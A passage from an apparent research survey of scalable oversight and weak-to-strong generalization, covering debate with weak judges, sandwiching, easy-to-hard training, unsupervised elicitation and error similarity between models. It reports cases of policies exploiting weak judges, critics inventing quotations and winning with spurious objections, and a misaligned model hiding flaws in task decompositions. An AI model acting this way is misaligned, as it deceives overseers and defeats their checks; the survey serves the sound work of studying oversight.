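By this calculation, training against a weak judge produced a policy clearly better than the judge even without debate, and debate added about 20 percentage points of PGR. The comparison with OpenAI's figures is rough because this judge graded solutions it could read, which may be easier than solving the problem. The policy's lead over the judge therefore isn't due purely to generalization.

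Both sets of figures also use peak accuracy, which overstates how well the baseline would do in practice because, as with OpenAI's students, an overseer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training. Debate may help most by making the stopping point matter less. Kenton and colleagues also consider this more important than the two-point rise in peak accuracy.

### A weaker judge, and a critic that cheats

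The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems alone. The policy exploited this judge sooner. One critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver answer the critique slowed it further. With that extra turn, the policy nearly matched the accuracy it had reached with the normal judge and one critique.

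Preliminary tests with the normal judge found no benefit from a rebuttal, in agreement with Elasky and colleagues. A rebuttal may therefore help only when the judge can't assess a critique without one. The handicapped judge's decisions improved even though the critic often invented quotations from the solution and the solver replied with capital letters and accusations.

In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver became about as accurate as usual, with or without a critic. They call this a mild test because a model that had acquired a tendency to deceive during training might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

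The results depended on limiting the critic's visible text to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew long, the judge sided with the critic on almost every problem, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic trained in debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. They report that in concurrent work on easier mathematics problems, the solver's accuracy rose while the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

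In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend using a critic that argues without regard for the truth, which they compare to a determined defense attorney. Developers would deploy only the solver's first answer, so the critic's honesty doesn't matter if pressure from the critic makes that answer better. But they acknowledge that a word limit may also exclude a sound critique of a subtle error.

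Another experiment suggests that the judge is part of the bottleneck. The researchers used correct answers to train the critic with two different rewards. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the right verdict. The strong critic could therefore learn to recognize many errors that it had trouble proving to a weak judge. This supports the second condition of Elasky and colleagues, that a good critic helps only if the judge can use what it says.

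The DeepMind study takes little from weak-to-strong research. Its related-work section lists weak-to-strong generalization among scalable oversight proposals, and an appendix contrasts its fixed judge with the weak supervisor that Lang and colleagues trained on debates. The name of the gap measure goes back to OpenAI's paper, but the training method does not. The main finding, that debate slows the exploitation of a weak judge, would be the same with any other measure.

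The weak judge represents a person in OpenAI's analogy, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton use it to represent a current AI model. They expect developers to have current models judge the next generation, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. If they are right, using a small model to grade a larger one is a small-scale version of the real procedure, and it matters less whether small models make the same mistakes as people.

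### Combinations that remain untried

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike proposes training a strong model on people's verdicts on debates so that it can judge new ones. Nobody appears to have tested this. Sang and colleagues and Lang and colleagues trained their students to answer questions rather than judge debates. DeepMind trained its debaters directly on a weak judge's verdicts, the approach Leike wanted to replace. The DeepMind critic that learned to classify solutions comes close to half of the plan, because it was a strong model learning to judge, but it learned from correct answers. The obvious next experiment is to train the critic on a weak judge's debate verdicts instead, then use it to reward the solver.

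Work outside debate has partly covered some of the other proposals. In *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Li and colleagues (2025) had a strong model organize its knowledge about each item into a simple decision tree. A weak model then picked the informative parts of the tree before recording a preference. This resembles Leike's combination of recursive reward modeling with weak-to-strong training.

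In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, the strong model learns to answer as it would if it had seen a weak model's critique. However, the method keeps only critiques that lead to a correct revised answer, so it needs correct answers, which an overseer of a superhuman model would lack. Some of the benefit may also come simply from trying again. On an instruction-following test, the strong model got at least one of 16 attempts right on 77.8% of items without critiques and on 90.8% with weak critiques. It still reached 88.0% with critiques chosen, where possible, because they had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

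Lang and colleagues list combining task decomposition with weak-to-strong training as future work, but no published study seems to have tried it. Nor does any seem to have tested Leike's idea of checking a model trained with scalable oversight against a reward model trained on weak labels, or Radhakrishnan's proposal to train on the verdicts that raters give confidently after reading a critique. Even the smallest step, training a student on debate-aided labels with the confidence loss, is missing.

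All of the verdicts in these training experiments came from models, but Leike's plan starts with human judgments. Khan and colleagues collected 953 human verdicts, which are the right kind of data for the plan but far fewer than the thousands of labels these students trained on.

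## Sandwiching, amplification and training on easy problems

Leike's plan depends on human judgments that are more accurate than people could make alone. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tried a simple way to get such judgments in the first sandwiching study. People chatted with an AI assistant that made frequent mistakes, then answered questions that were hard for both them and the assistant.

### People with an unreliable assistant

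The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained by RLHF to be helpful. One set of 100 questions came from MMLU, where many questions require specialist knowledge. Another 100 came from QuALITY, whose stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had only five minutes for each QuALITY question, so they had to rely on the assistant, which had the full text. Participants could ask the assistant anything and restart the conversation at any time.

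| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the assistant, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants learned to trust the assistant on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They found it useful to ask for definitions before asking the question itself, and to ask about each answer choice in a fresh conversation to expose inconsistencies. For the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up. These habits didn't catch every error, and even when the combined vote was at the highest confidence on the scale, it was right on only 81% of MMLU questions and 88% of QuALITY questions.

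The study reported results from only four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each task who scored higher unaided than the model's best result, since sandwiching needs participants who know less than the model. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do for the overseer of a superhuman model. This feedback probably taught participants little about the material, because their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of their work.

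### What the 2023 experiments changed

Burns and colleagues kept the idea of a weak party, a strong party and hidden correct answers, but rearranged nearly everything else.

| | 2022 sandwiching study | 2023 weak-to-strong experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Weak party | People who lack the knowledge or the reading time | A small model finetuned on correct labels |
| Strong party | A chat assistant | A larger base model |
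| Contact between them | People question the assistant before answering | None |
| Source of correct answers | Existing answer keys | Existing labels |
| What the researchers train | Nothing | The strong model, on the weak party's labels |
| Whose accuracy counts | The assisted people's | The strong model's |

Bowman and colleagues left out training to keep their experiment simple, though they expected that developers could use the assisted answers to improve the model. Finetuning a model on their participants' MMLU answers, which were about 75% accurate, could have shown whether generalization adds anything to the 18 points that people gained from assistance. Burns and colleagues included training but not assistance, so their results don't show this either.

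The idea of replacing the person with a small model predates 2023. Burns and colleagues cite a 2022 proposal for running sandwiching tests without people. If the two models in such a test differ only in ability, the weak one does best by copying the strong one's answers, so the experiment doesn't test oversight. The 2023 design avoids this problem because the supervisor never sees the student's answers.

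Burns and colleagues suggested checking whether small models were a fair substitute for human supervisors by having third-grade pupils supervise the strongest available models and comparing the results. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

Adults have supplied weak labels for a strong model, however. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) chose the task of guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, because language models are far better at it than people. Human labels for 48 training examples were 53.8% accurate, hardly better than chance. A Llama model reached about 80% accuracy when prompted with correct labels, and less when prompted with the human labels. This is only a rough counterpart to the OpenAI experiments, because the labels were few and the researchers put them in the prompt instead of finetuning on them.

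### When people defer to the model

The 2022 result doesn't show how the assistant helped. Participants could have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest. This strategy would outperform both the person and the assistant working alone, even if no one detected any of the assistant's errors. It would stop helping once the assistant could correctly answer every question the person could.

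In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the 2022 data and found signs of this. On MMLU, participants who exchanged more than one turn with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Perhaps the questioning helped little, but people may also have talked longest about the questions they found hardest.

The researchers then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would help little. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants could question GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually right. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for each answer.

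People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. Always accepting the model's direct answer would have scored 75%, which is significantly higher (p = 0.007). Reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall. In a second study, participants checked long answers from GPT-4 by searching the web. They became more confident in the answers even when the answers were false, with or without guidance from GPT-4 on what to research.

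The experiment also tested whether a model could learn from the way people questioned it. Participants could earn a bonus if showing GPT-3.5 one of their conversations and telling it to imitate their strategy raised its accuracy on 72 new questions by at least 10 percentage points, but nobody earned it. The best conversations raised accuracy from 75% to 84.9%, and some of that gain is probably luck, since it is the highest of 192 results.

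Recchia and colleagues based their predictions about accuracy on the 2022 study and adapted its participant guidelines. They mention the OpenAI experiments only as one line of work on how feedback from a weaker system might improve a stronger one. Their results are still relevant to combining the two approaches, because a supervisor who defers to the model gives the model's own mistakes back to it as labels, as an easily persuaded debate judge does.

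### Amplification after 2023

In 2023, Leike and Radhakrishnan proposed training a strong student on the labels of an overseer who works by decomposition, but no published experiment appears to have done this. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes amplification and recursive reward modeling as early theoretical models that were followed by practical work, largely on critiques, sandwiching and debate.

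Research on decomposition continued, but the training was applied to the model that splits up the task. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024) trained Code Llama, an open model, to divide a program into parts so that a supervisor could check it more easily. The training examples were helpful decompositions produced with GPT-4. The trained model helped both human and AI supervisors more than GPT-4 did when simply asked to split up a solution. The study aimed to improve the supervisors' verdicts and did not go on to use them for weak-to-strong training.

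*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* goes further and argues that, because people can't break up very complex tasks, a stronger AI should learn to divide them into pieces that a human-level AI can judge. In the 2018 scheme of Christiano and colleagues, a person split the task and the models did the pieces. Having the strong model split the task means that people's ability to do so is no longer a limit, but it also removes a safeguard, because a misaligned model could choose pieces that each look harmless and hide the flaw in how they fit together.

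*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* uses a training cycle similar to the one in amplification. In both, the model learns to do unaided what it could do with help, and each round starts from the improved model. But here the help comes from a weak critic instead of from dividing the task.

The contribution of such a critic is uncertain. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the strong model solved 71.7% on the first attempt and 75.0% after revising its answers in response to critiques, a difference of two problems. The critic alone solved 40%.

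### Reliable labels on easier problems

Amplification turns a hard question into easier ones that people can answer. A simpler option is to train the model on labels for different, easy questions and hope that it also does well on the hard ones. Burns and colleagues call this easy-to-hard generalization and discuss it in an appendix. The labels are correct, so the student has no errors to copy, but the training data no longer resembles the tasks that matter.

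*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) reported a larger test a month after the OpenAI study. It describes that study as concurrent work, so the OpenAI study probably didn't prompt it. The researchers used four sets of questions, on school science, college-level science and mathematics, general knowledge, and arithmetic word problems. They separated easy questions from hard ones in seven ways, including by school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the main results come from Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. The model learned from ten or fewer examples in its prompt, or from 160 examples when the researchers finetuned it or trained a simple classifier on its internal activations.

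Their measure is the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

$$\mathrm{SGR}=\frac{\text{Easy}-\text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard}-\text{Unsupervised}}.$$

All three terms are accuracies on hard questions. "Easy" and "Hard" refer to the questions the model learned from, and "Unsupervised" means the same model was given no examples. SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. On the school science and college-level questions, a prompt with easy examples worked as well as one with hard examples.

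SGR looks like PGR, but it starts from the strong model's own unsupervised performance instead of the weak supervisor's. Hase and colleagues chose this baseline because a strong model without any training often does much better than a weak model with it. Suppose a weak supervisor scores 60%, the untrained strong model 75%, the student 80% and the ceiling 85%. PGR is then

$$\frac{80-60}{85-60}=0.8,$$

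while the same student measured from the untrained strong model recovers only

$$\frac{80-75}{85-75}=0.5.$$

In this example, PGR treats 15 points that the strong model already had as a gain from the weak labels. The criticism also applies to the 2023 language tasks, where large models often did nearly as well with a few examples in the prompt as they did after finetuning on correct labels.

Hase and colleagues say their study also differs from OpenAI's because it uses public data and open models, and because it defines difficulty partly by what people find hard, which doesn't correlate well with what models find hard.

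Burns and colleagues wrote that they wanted generalization as large as the leap from third-grade supervisors to twelfth-grade students. Hase and colleagues tested a similar leap, from easy questions to hard ones. When they gave the model eighth-grade science questions as examples and tested it on college science and mathematics, it recovered 74% of the gap. With third-grade questions it recovered 57%, so the method weakens as the distance grows, but not abruptly.

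They also found that if hard questions cost twice as much to label, training on twice as many easy ones was more often than not the better choice. The same held when at least 10% of easy labels were wrong and hard labels were wrong twice as often. This matters for weak-to-strong training because an overseer with a fixed budget can choose between poor labels on the real task and good labels on an easier one.

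Hase and colleagues conclude that the scalable oversight problem "may be easier than previously thought". They tested only hard questions that people can already answer, because they needed correct answers to score the results, and they acknowledge that their findings may not extend to unsolved scientific questions. They also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some test questions during pretraining.

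### Training an evaluator on easy problems

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used easy problems to train both the model that produces the answers and an evaluator. They expected judging a solution to generalize to hard problems better than writing one. They used MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, with solutions for levels 1 to 3 and only the questions for levels 4 and 5. The evaluator was a reward model that checked each step of a solution, so the method partly retains amplification's idea that an overseer can judge a hard task piece by piece.

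The evaluator was most useful for choosing among many attempts. The researchers sampled many solutions to a problem and took a vote on the final answer, with each solution weighted according to the evaluator's score. This beat a simple majority vote, and by a wider margin on harder problems. In programming, when an evaluator trained on introductory problems picked the best of 16 attempts, a 34-billion-parameter model fully solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, up from 6.0% with a single attempt.

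Reinforcement learning against the evaluator raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 34.0% on a 500-problem test, ahead of 33.0% for the best previous model trained on every level, but nearly all of the improvement came on easy problems. Accuracy on those rose from 44.1% to 53.8%, while on levels 4 and 5 it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more problems out of 262. Another training algorithm reached the same figures without using the hard questions.

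The researchers also chose which version of each model to keep by its accuracy on 500 other problems from all five levels, so correct answers to hard problems had some influence on the result. Such answers had a similar influence when Burns and colleagues reported the best point to stop training.

Sun and colleagues define their project by contrast with the 2023 paper, using a different supervisor and a different measure. A diagram compares "Burns' Analogy", in which weak models give unreliable labels on hard tasks, with their own, in which people give reliable labels on easy ones. They considered a measure like PGR but rejected it because models trained only on easy problems sometimes beat those trained on all of them, which were supposed to be the ceiling, so the ratio can exceed 1. An OpenAI Superalignment grant helped pay for the work.

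*EnsemW2S* (2025) combines the two designs. Several weak models learn from data that people can label, then jointly supervise a strong student on harder data by combining their predictions one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The labels on the easier data are reliable, but the student again has to overcome its supervisors' errors on the hard problems.

### Doing without the supervisor

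Burns and colleagues assume that the strong model already knows the answers. If so, weak labels may do more harm than good. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by the same three researchers who trained students on debate-aided labels, uses a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can answer. The model trains on its own answers to those questions and on weak labels for the rest. This method did better than competing methods on three benchmarks.

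Wen and colleagues dispense with weak labels altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that fit together according to the pretrained model. For a set $D$ of items $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-\mathcal{I}(D).$$

The sum measures how well the model $P_\theta$ predicts each label from all the others. $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same math problem both labeled correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, the method can get a high score by giving every item the same label.

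For example, suppose each item is a claim about which of two actions is more harmless. Two claims compare honesty with lying, one favoring each, and another two compare writing correct code with cheating on its tests. If the labels favor honesty and correct code, a model that has learned the concept of harmlessness can easily predict each label from the others.

Trying every combination of labels would take far too long. ICM starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an item, gives it the label the model rates most likely and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, so it doesn't get stuck. The model then trains on the finished labels.

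On judging mathematical solutions, a model trained this way scored 77.0%, against 78.1% for one trained on correct labels. On recognizing common misconceptions, the scores were 90.9% and 92.0%. On choosing the better of two chatbot replies, Wen and colleagues compared ICM with real human labels, one per item, and ICM scored 68.0% against 65.5%. They also gave models labels that were just as accurate as ICM's but had random errors, and these worked less well. The accuracy of a set of labels therefore doesn't fully determine how much a student learns from it.

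The largest test covered reward modeling, on which the 2023 students had done worst, and reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had left out. Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Another Anthropic reward model scored both assistants, and its scores may differ from people's judgments.

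Collin Burns and Jan Leike worked on both the 2023 paper and ICM, by which time they were at Anthropic. The earlier paper had also suggested looking for answers that are consistent and "natural" to the model, because researchers can measure such properties without correct labels. Wen and colleagues call ICM a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervision. That stretches the term, since there is no supervisor to outperform. The idea is also older than the term, because in 2022 Burns had published an unsupervised method for finding knowledge stored in models.

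Even without labels, someone still has to tell the model what to judge, and Wen and colleagues suggest using scalable oversight to check that it interprets those instructions correctly. They illustrate the need for human input with a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The instructions didn't reveal this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing. A weak supervisor who liked such poems could have conveyed the preference with a few labels.

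*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats debate, ICM and bootstrapping as ways of finding the most coherent set of answers, meaning the simplest to describe given what the pretrained model has learned. Preferring coherent answers keeps a model from overfitting a small number of labels. The theory shows that a pretrained model is the best available standard of coherence for this purpose. But answers can be coherent because they all follow some pattern other than the truth.

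That happened often in the tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), which used datasets built with difficulties that ordinary benchmarks lack. In one, public statements varied in both accuracy and political leaning, and most methods meant to identify the accurate statements sorted them by political leaning instead. In another, nearly all the training examples were harmless computer commands, and the model had to recognize malicious ones. A third mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer, to test whether the model would be less confident about the opinions.

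No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method did well reliably. Canavan and colleagues also tried merging several unsupervised predictors, and combining unsupervised methods with easy-to-hard ones in the hope that easy labels would point the model toward truth rather than politics. Both approaches helped only in part.

The negative results apply less directly to the most successful earlier studies. Instead of ICM, Canavan and colleagues tested a method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. Their easy-to-hard method was a simple classifier trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger. Comparing numbers differs from political fact-checking much more than easy mathematics problems differ from hard ones.

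## Tests of whether weak models resemble human supervisors

Most supervisors in weak-to-strong research are small language models. The results apply to people only if small models make the same kinds of mistakes as people and strong models respond to those mistakes in the same way. Burns and colleagues named two differences that could make their results too optimistic.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" calls the first difference between its experiments and human supervision "imitation saliency". Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, since they learn from so much human writing. Such a model, finetuned on human judgments, might learn to give the answer a person would give, even when it could give a better one. The student models in the 2023 experiments had no comparable practice at predicting small models, so it was harder for them to imitate their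 supervisors.

The second is "pretraining leakage". The students' pretraining data included a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well, and very probably questions much like the simple science questions in SciQ. Weak labels then only have to bring out a kind of answer that was already common in that data. A superhuman model might have acquired its best abilities without any examples of them in its training data, for instance through reinforcement learning, and those abilities could be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, because prompts work best on tasks that resemble the pretraining text.

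Both differences would matter even with a fully cooperative model. A model that deliberately undermines its training is a separate problem.

### Errors that are easy to copy

To test the first difference, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor easy to copy. They added a sentence to every prompt that stated whether the supervisor had labeled the answer correct and asked for the student's own judgment. The student could then match its training labels perfectly by repeating the supervisor's label. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary finetuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its results varied so much that the average means little.

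This is an extreme case, because a real overseer's verdict wouldn't appear in the question. But a model that can predict the verdict accurately can imitate it without being shown it. The experiment therefore gives a rough idea of the worst effect imitation could have, and in it the 2023 result almost disappears.

Another experiment varied how well the student could copy the errors in its training labels. The researchers took one model's internal representation of each SciQ question, a long list of numbers, and trained simple classifiers on it. The supervisors used only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 numbers, while the student used them all. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest of the list, and it did hardly better than its supervisors. The researchers then randomly flipped some correct labels to match the accuracy of each supervisor's labels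 exactly. When trained on these labels, the student became much more accurate than the labels themselves.

The pattern of a supervisor's errors can affect what a student learns, even when the error rate stays the same. Suppose 70% of the labels are right. If the errors are random, a student that always answers correctly matches 70% of the labels, and no general rule does better. If the supervisor is wrong on exactly the longest 30% of questions, the rule "answer correctly, but give the wrong answer to long questions" matches every label, so training favors that rule.

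Burns and colleagues tested how different kinds of supervisor error affect the student on three of their language datasets. They flipped correct labels on the longest questions, the shortest questions, the questions where the strong ceiling model was least sure, the questions where it was most confidently right, or at random. Performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely, even though the labels always matched the accuracy of a real weak supervisor. The student soon learned the errors when they were on the longest questions, but it often kept improving throughout training when they were random.

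In a third version of the SciQ experiment, the researchers randomly flipped some of the labels from the supervisor that used 300 numbers. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, because it averaged out the noise but kept the supervisor's own mistakes. This is a reason to doubt Radhakrishnan's suggestion of adding noise to an overseer's labels so that the student can't copy them exactly.

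People's mistakes are unlikely to be random. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people judge arguments by what they already believe, and a model trained on enough human writing could learn to predict such a bias. A developer therefore couldn't use the accuracy of human labels alone to predict how well a student trained on them would do.

### EleutherAI's attempts to prevent copying

In its 2024 replication, EleutherAI confirmed the basic effect and also tried to make students copy their supervisors less. The team attributes the effect to the student's prior from pretraining. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, because those rules fit the labels exactly, but the student can still learn the truth if its prior strongly favors it. On this view, keeping the student close to that prior should help. The team tried to do this with the confidence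 loss, whose apparent benefit could be due to chance, and with four other methods.

| Change to the training | Result |
|---|---|
| Student relabels its training data, and a fresh copy trains on the new labels, for two rounds | No consistent improvement |
| Penalty for uncertain predictions | Not convincingly better |
| Training only on items the student is unsure about | Not convincingly better |
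| Simple classifiers on the strong model's activations, used to answer directly, relabel the data or discard suspect labels | Poor on many datasets, occasionally better |

EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. It also warns that the negative results may not hold for larger models.

Figures from a later study with a very similar setup make the suggestion doubtful. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the same tasks, using the confidence loss. On average, the supervisors were right 79.2% of the time, the students 82.5%, and the same strong models trained on correct labels 86.3%. From these averages,

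$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{82.5-79.2}{86.3-79.2}=\frac{3.3}{7.1}\approx 0.46,$$

so more than half of the gap remained. Some of the remainder may be knowledge that the strong models gained from the correct labels rather than knowledge they already had, but EleutherAI's suggestion requires nearly all of it to be.

### What disagreement can guarantee

If copying is the danger, a student that disagrees with its supervisor should be a good sign. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a precise version of this idea. They study regression, where a model predicts a number, such as how well a molecule dissolves in water. The distance between two functions $f$ and $g$ is their average squared difference over the data:

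$$d(f,g)=\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big].$$

Let $t$ be the true function, $w$ the weak supervisor and $s$ the student. The student can learn any function in a set $V$, and training picks the one closest to the supervisor's labels. The theorem makes two assumptions about $V$. It is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in $V$ is also in $V$. This holds, for example, when finetuning changes only the last linear layer of a network. And $V$ contains the true function, so the student could in principle learn the task perfectly. Then

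$$d(s,t)\le d(w,t)-d(s,w).$$

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the disagreement between student and supervisor, which Charikar and colleagues call the misfit. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12.

The proof starts by splitting the supervisor's error into parts:

$$d(w,t)=d(s,t)+d(s,w)+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(t-s)(s-w)\big].$$

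The theorem follows if the last term isn't negative. To see that it can't be, suppose the student moves a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way toward the truth, to $s+\varepsilon(t-s)$. This function is a weighted average of $s$ and $t$, so it is also in $V$. Its distance from the supervisor is

$$d(s,w)+2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[(t-s)(s-w)\big]+\varepsilon^2 d(s,t).$$

If the middle term were negative, a small enough step would bring the student closer to the supervisor than $s$ is. But $s$ is the closest function in $V$, so the middle term must be zero or positive.

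The theorem also shows that the student gains nothing if $V$ contains the supervisor's own function, because the closest function to the supervisor is then the supervisor itself. The misfit is zero and the student's error stays at 0.20. In this setting, the student improves on its supervisor only because it cannot reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. A superhuman model that could represent both the truth and a person's mistaken judgments would gain nothing if it fitted the labels as closely as possible. This is the same problem as in the trivial-copying experiment.

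Measuring the misfit doesn't require correct answers. If $V$ contains the truth, an overseer who observed a misfit of 0.08 could conclude that the student had improved on the supervisor by at least that much. But the overseer can't check that condition without correct answers. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that a model with a poor representation of the data learned from a model with a good one, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy. A misfit of 0.08 could therefore mean an improvement or a deterioration, and the overseer would still need the independent check that EleutherAI called for.

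Charikar and colleagues proved a looser version of the bound for students that can only come close to the truth and train on limited data. This version adds error terms that shrink as the student's representation improves and the data grows. On three datasets of molecular properties, the students' improvement followed the misfit closely. The researchers also used the bound to choose among strong models trained by eight different supervisors. They picked the best model on two datasets, but on the third they picked one with an error of 5.00 when the best had 3.84. For half of the supervisors on one dataset, the bound was negative, which is impossible for an error, so the additional terms clearly matter. Using the bound this way also requires knowing the supervisor's true error, which takes some correct answers to measure.

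Most of the 2023 tasks involved classification rather than regression. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification with the usual cross-entropy loss. They also relaxed the convexity assumption by letting the student be a weighted average of several strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as the number of models grows. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adapts the proof to another measure of the difference between predicted probabilities, but still assumes convexity. When developers finetune a whole network, the set of functions it can learn generally isn't convex. Charikar and colleagues found the same relationship in small experiments with nonconvex sets, but their proof doesn't cover such sets.

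### Models that make the same mistakes

Goel and colleagues measured how similar two models' errors are before any weak-to-strong training. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the measure has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. An older measure on which they build does this with

$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

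Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two models with 90% accuracy would agree in this sense on $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of questions by chance. If they agree on 91%, then $k=0.09/0.18=0.5$. Goel and colleagues' version also uses the models' stated probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

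Students gained more from weak labels on tasks where their errors were initially less like their supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models. This may partly explain why results vary so much from task to task, a question that Burns and colleagues left open.

Part of the gain came from knowledge that the supervisor had and the student lacked. When the supervisor was wrong and the strong ceiling model was right, the students answered correctly 71.9% of the time, drawing on their own knowledge. When the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the students answered correctly 42.2% of the time, which Goel and colleagues attribute to what the students learned from the supervisor. The usual ceiling is therefore too low, because a student that combined both models'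 knowledge could exceed it. The supervisors in this study were more accurate than the strong models were before training (79.2% against 75.1%), so they were weak only in size and in what they could achieve after finetuning.

Human errors probably differ from a model's, but they could still be very easy for the model to predict, so the difference alone doesn't show that people would be good supervisors. The rule about long questions is an example of an error that is unlike the student's own but easy for it to learn. Goel and colleagues measured how different the errors were, while Burns and colleagues varied how easily the student could copy them.

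The study bears more directly on AI judges. Nine models judged whether answers from 39 models were right, without an answer key. Judges were more lenient toward models whose errors resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model in the same family, but only 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Choosing a judge from another developer doesn't avoid the problem if the two models make similar mistakes.

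Models that make similar errors may be getting harder to avoid. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar errors, even after allowing for chance agreement. If this trend continues, a panel of AI judges will provide less independent evidence than its size suggests, and an AI critic may miss the same flaw as the model it criticizes, even if the two come from different developers.

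The evidence is limited to correlations on multiple-choice and classification tasks. Goel and colleagues note that proving causation would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable. The trend also comes from comparing models of about equal ability, so it is less informative about a small judge and a much larger debater. Goel and colleagues suggest studying similarity in debate next.

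### What pretraining contributes

Burns and colleagues ran one small test of pretraining leakage, an image experiment in which the student models had seen no labels in pretraining yet outperformed their supervisor. Weak labels can therefore bring out an ability that the model never saw demonstrated. But classifying photographs is a modest ability, and the researchers call the experiment only a proof of concept.

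Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, examined how such generalization develops during pretraining. They tested 154 checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from that of OLMo-7B, both open models. Models with about one billion parameters provided weak labels for which of two chatbot replies was more helpful or more harmless. The researchers trained only a final linear layer on these labels, so the result depended on what each checkpoint already represented.

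The earliest copies, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, did worse than their supervisors. Later copies overtook the supervisors, after which performance leveled off and fluctuated. A copy's success was closely related to how well a simple linear classifier could read the right answer from its activations, and less closely to how well the copy predicted text.

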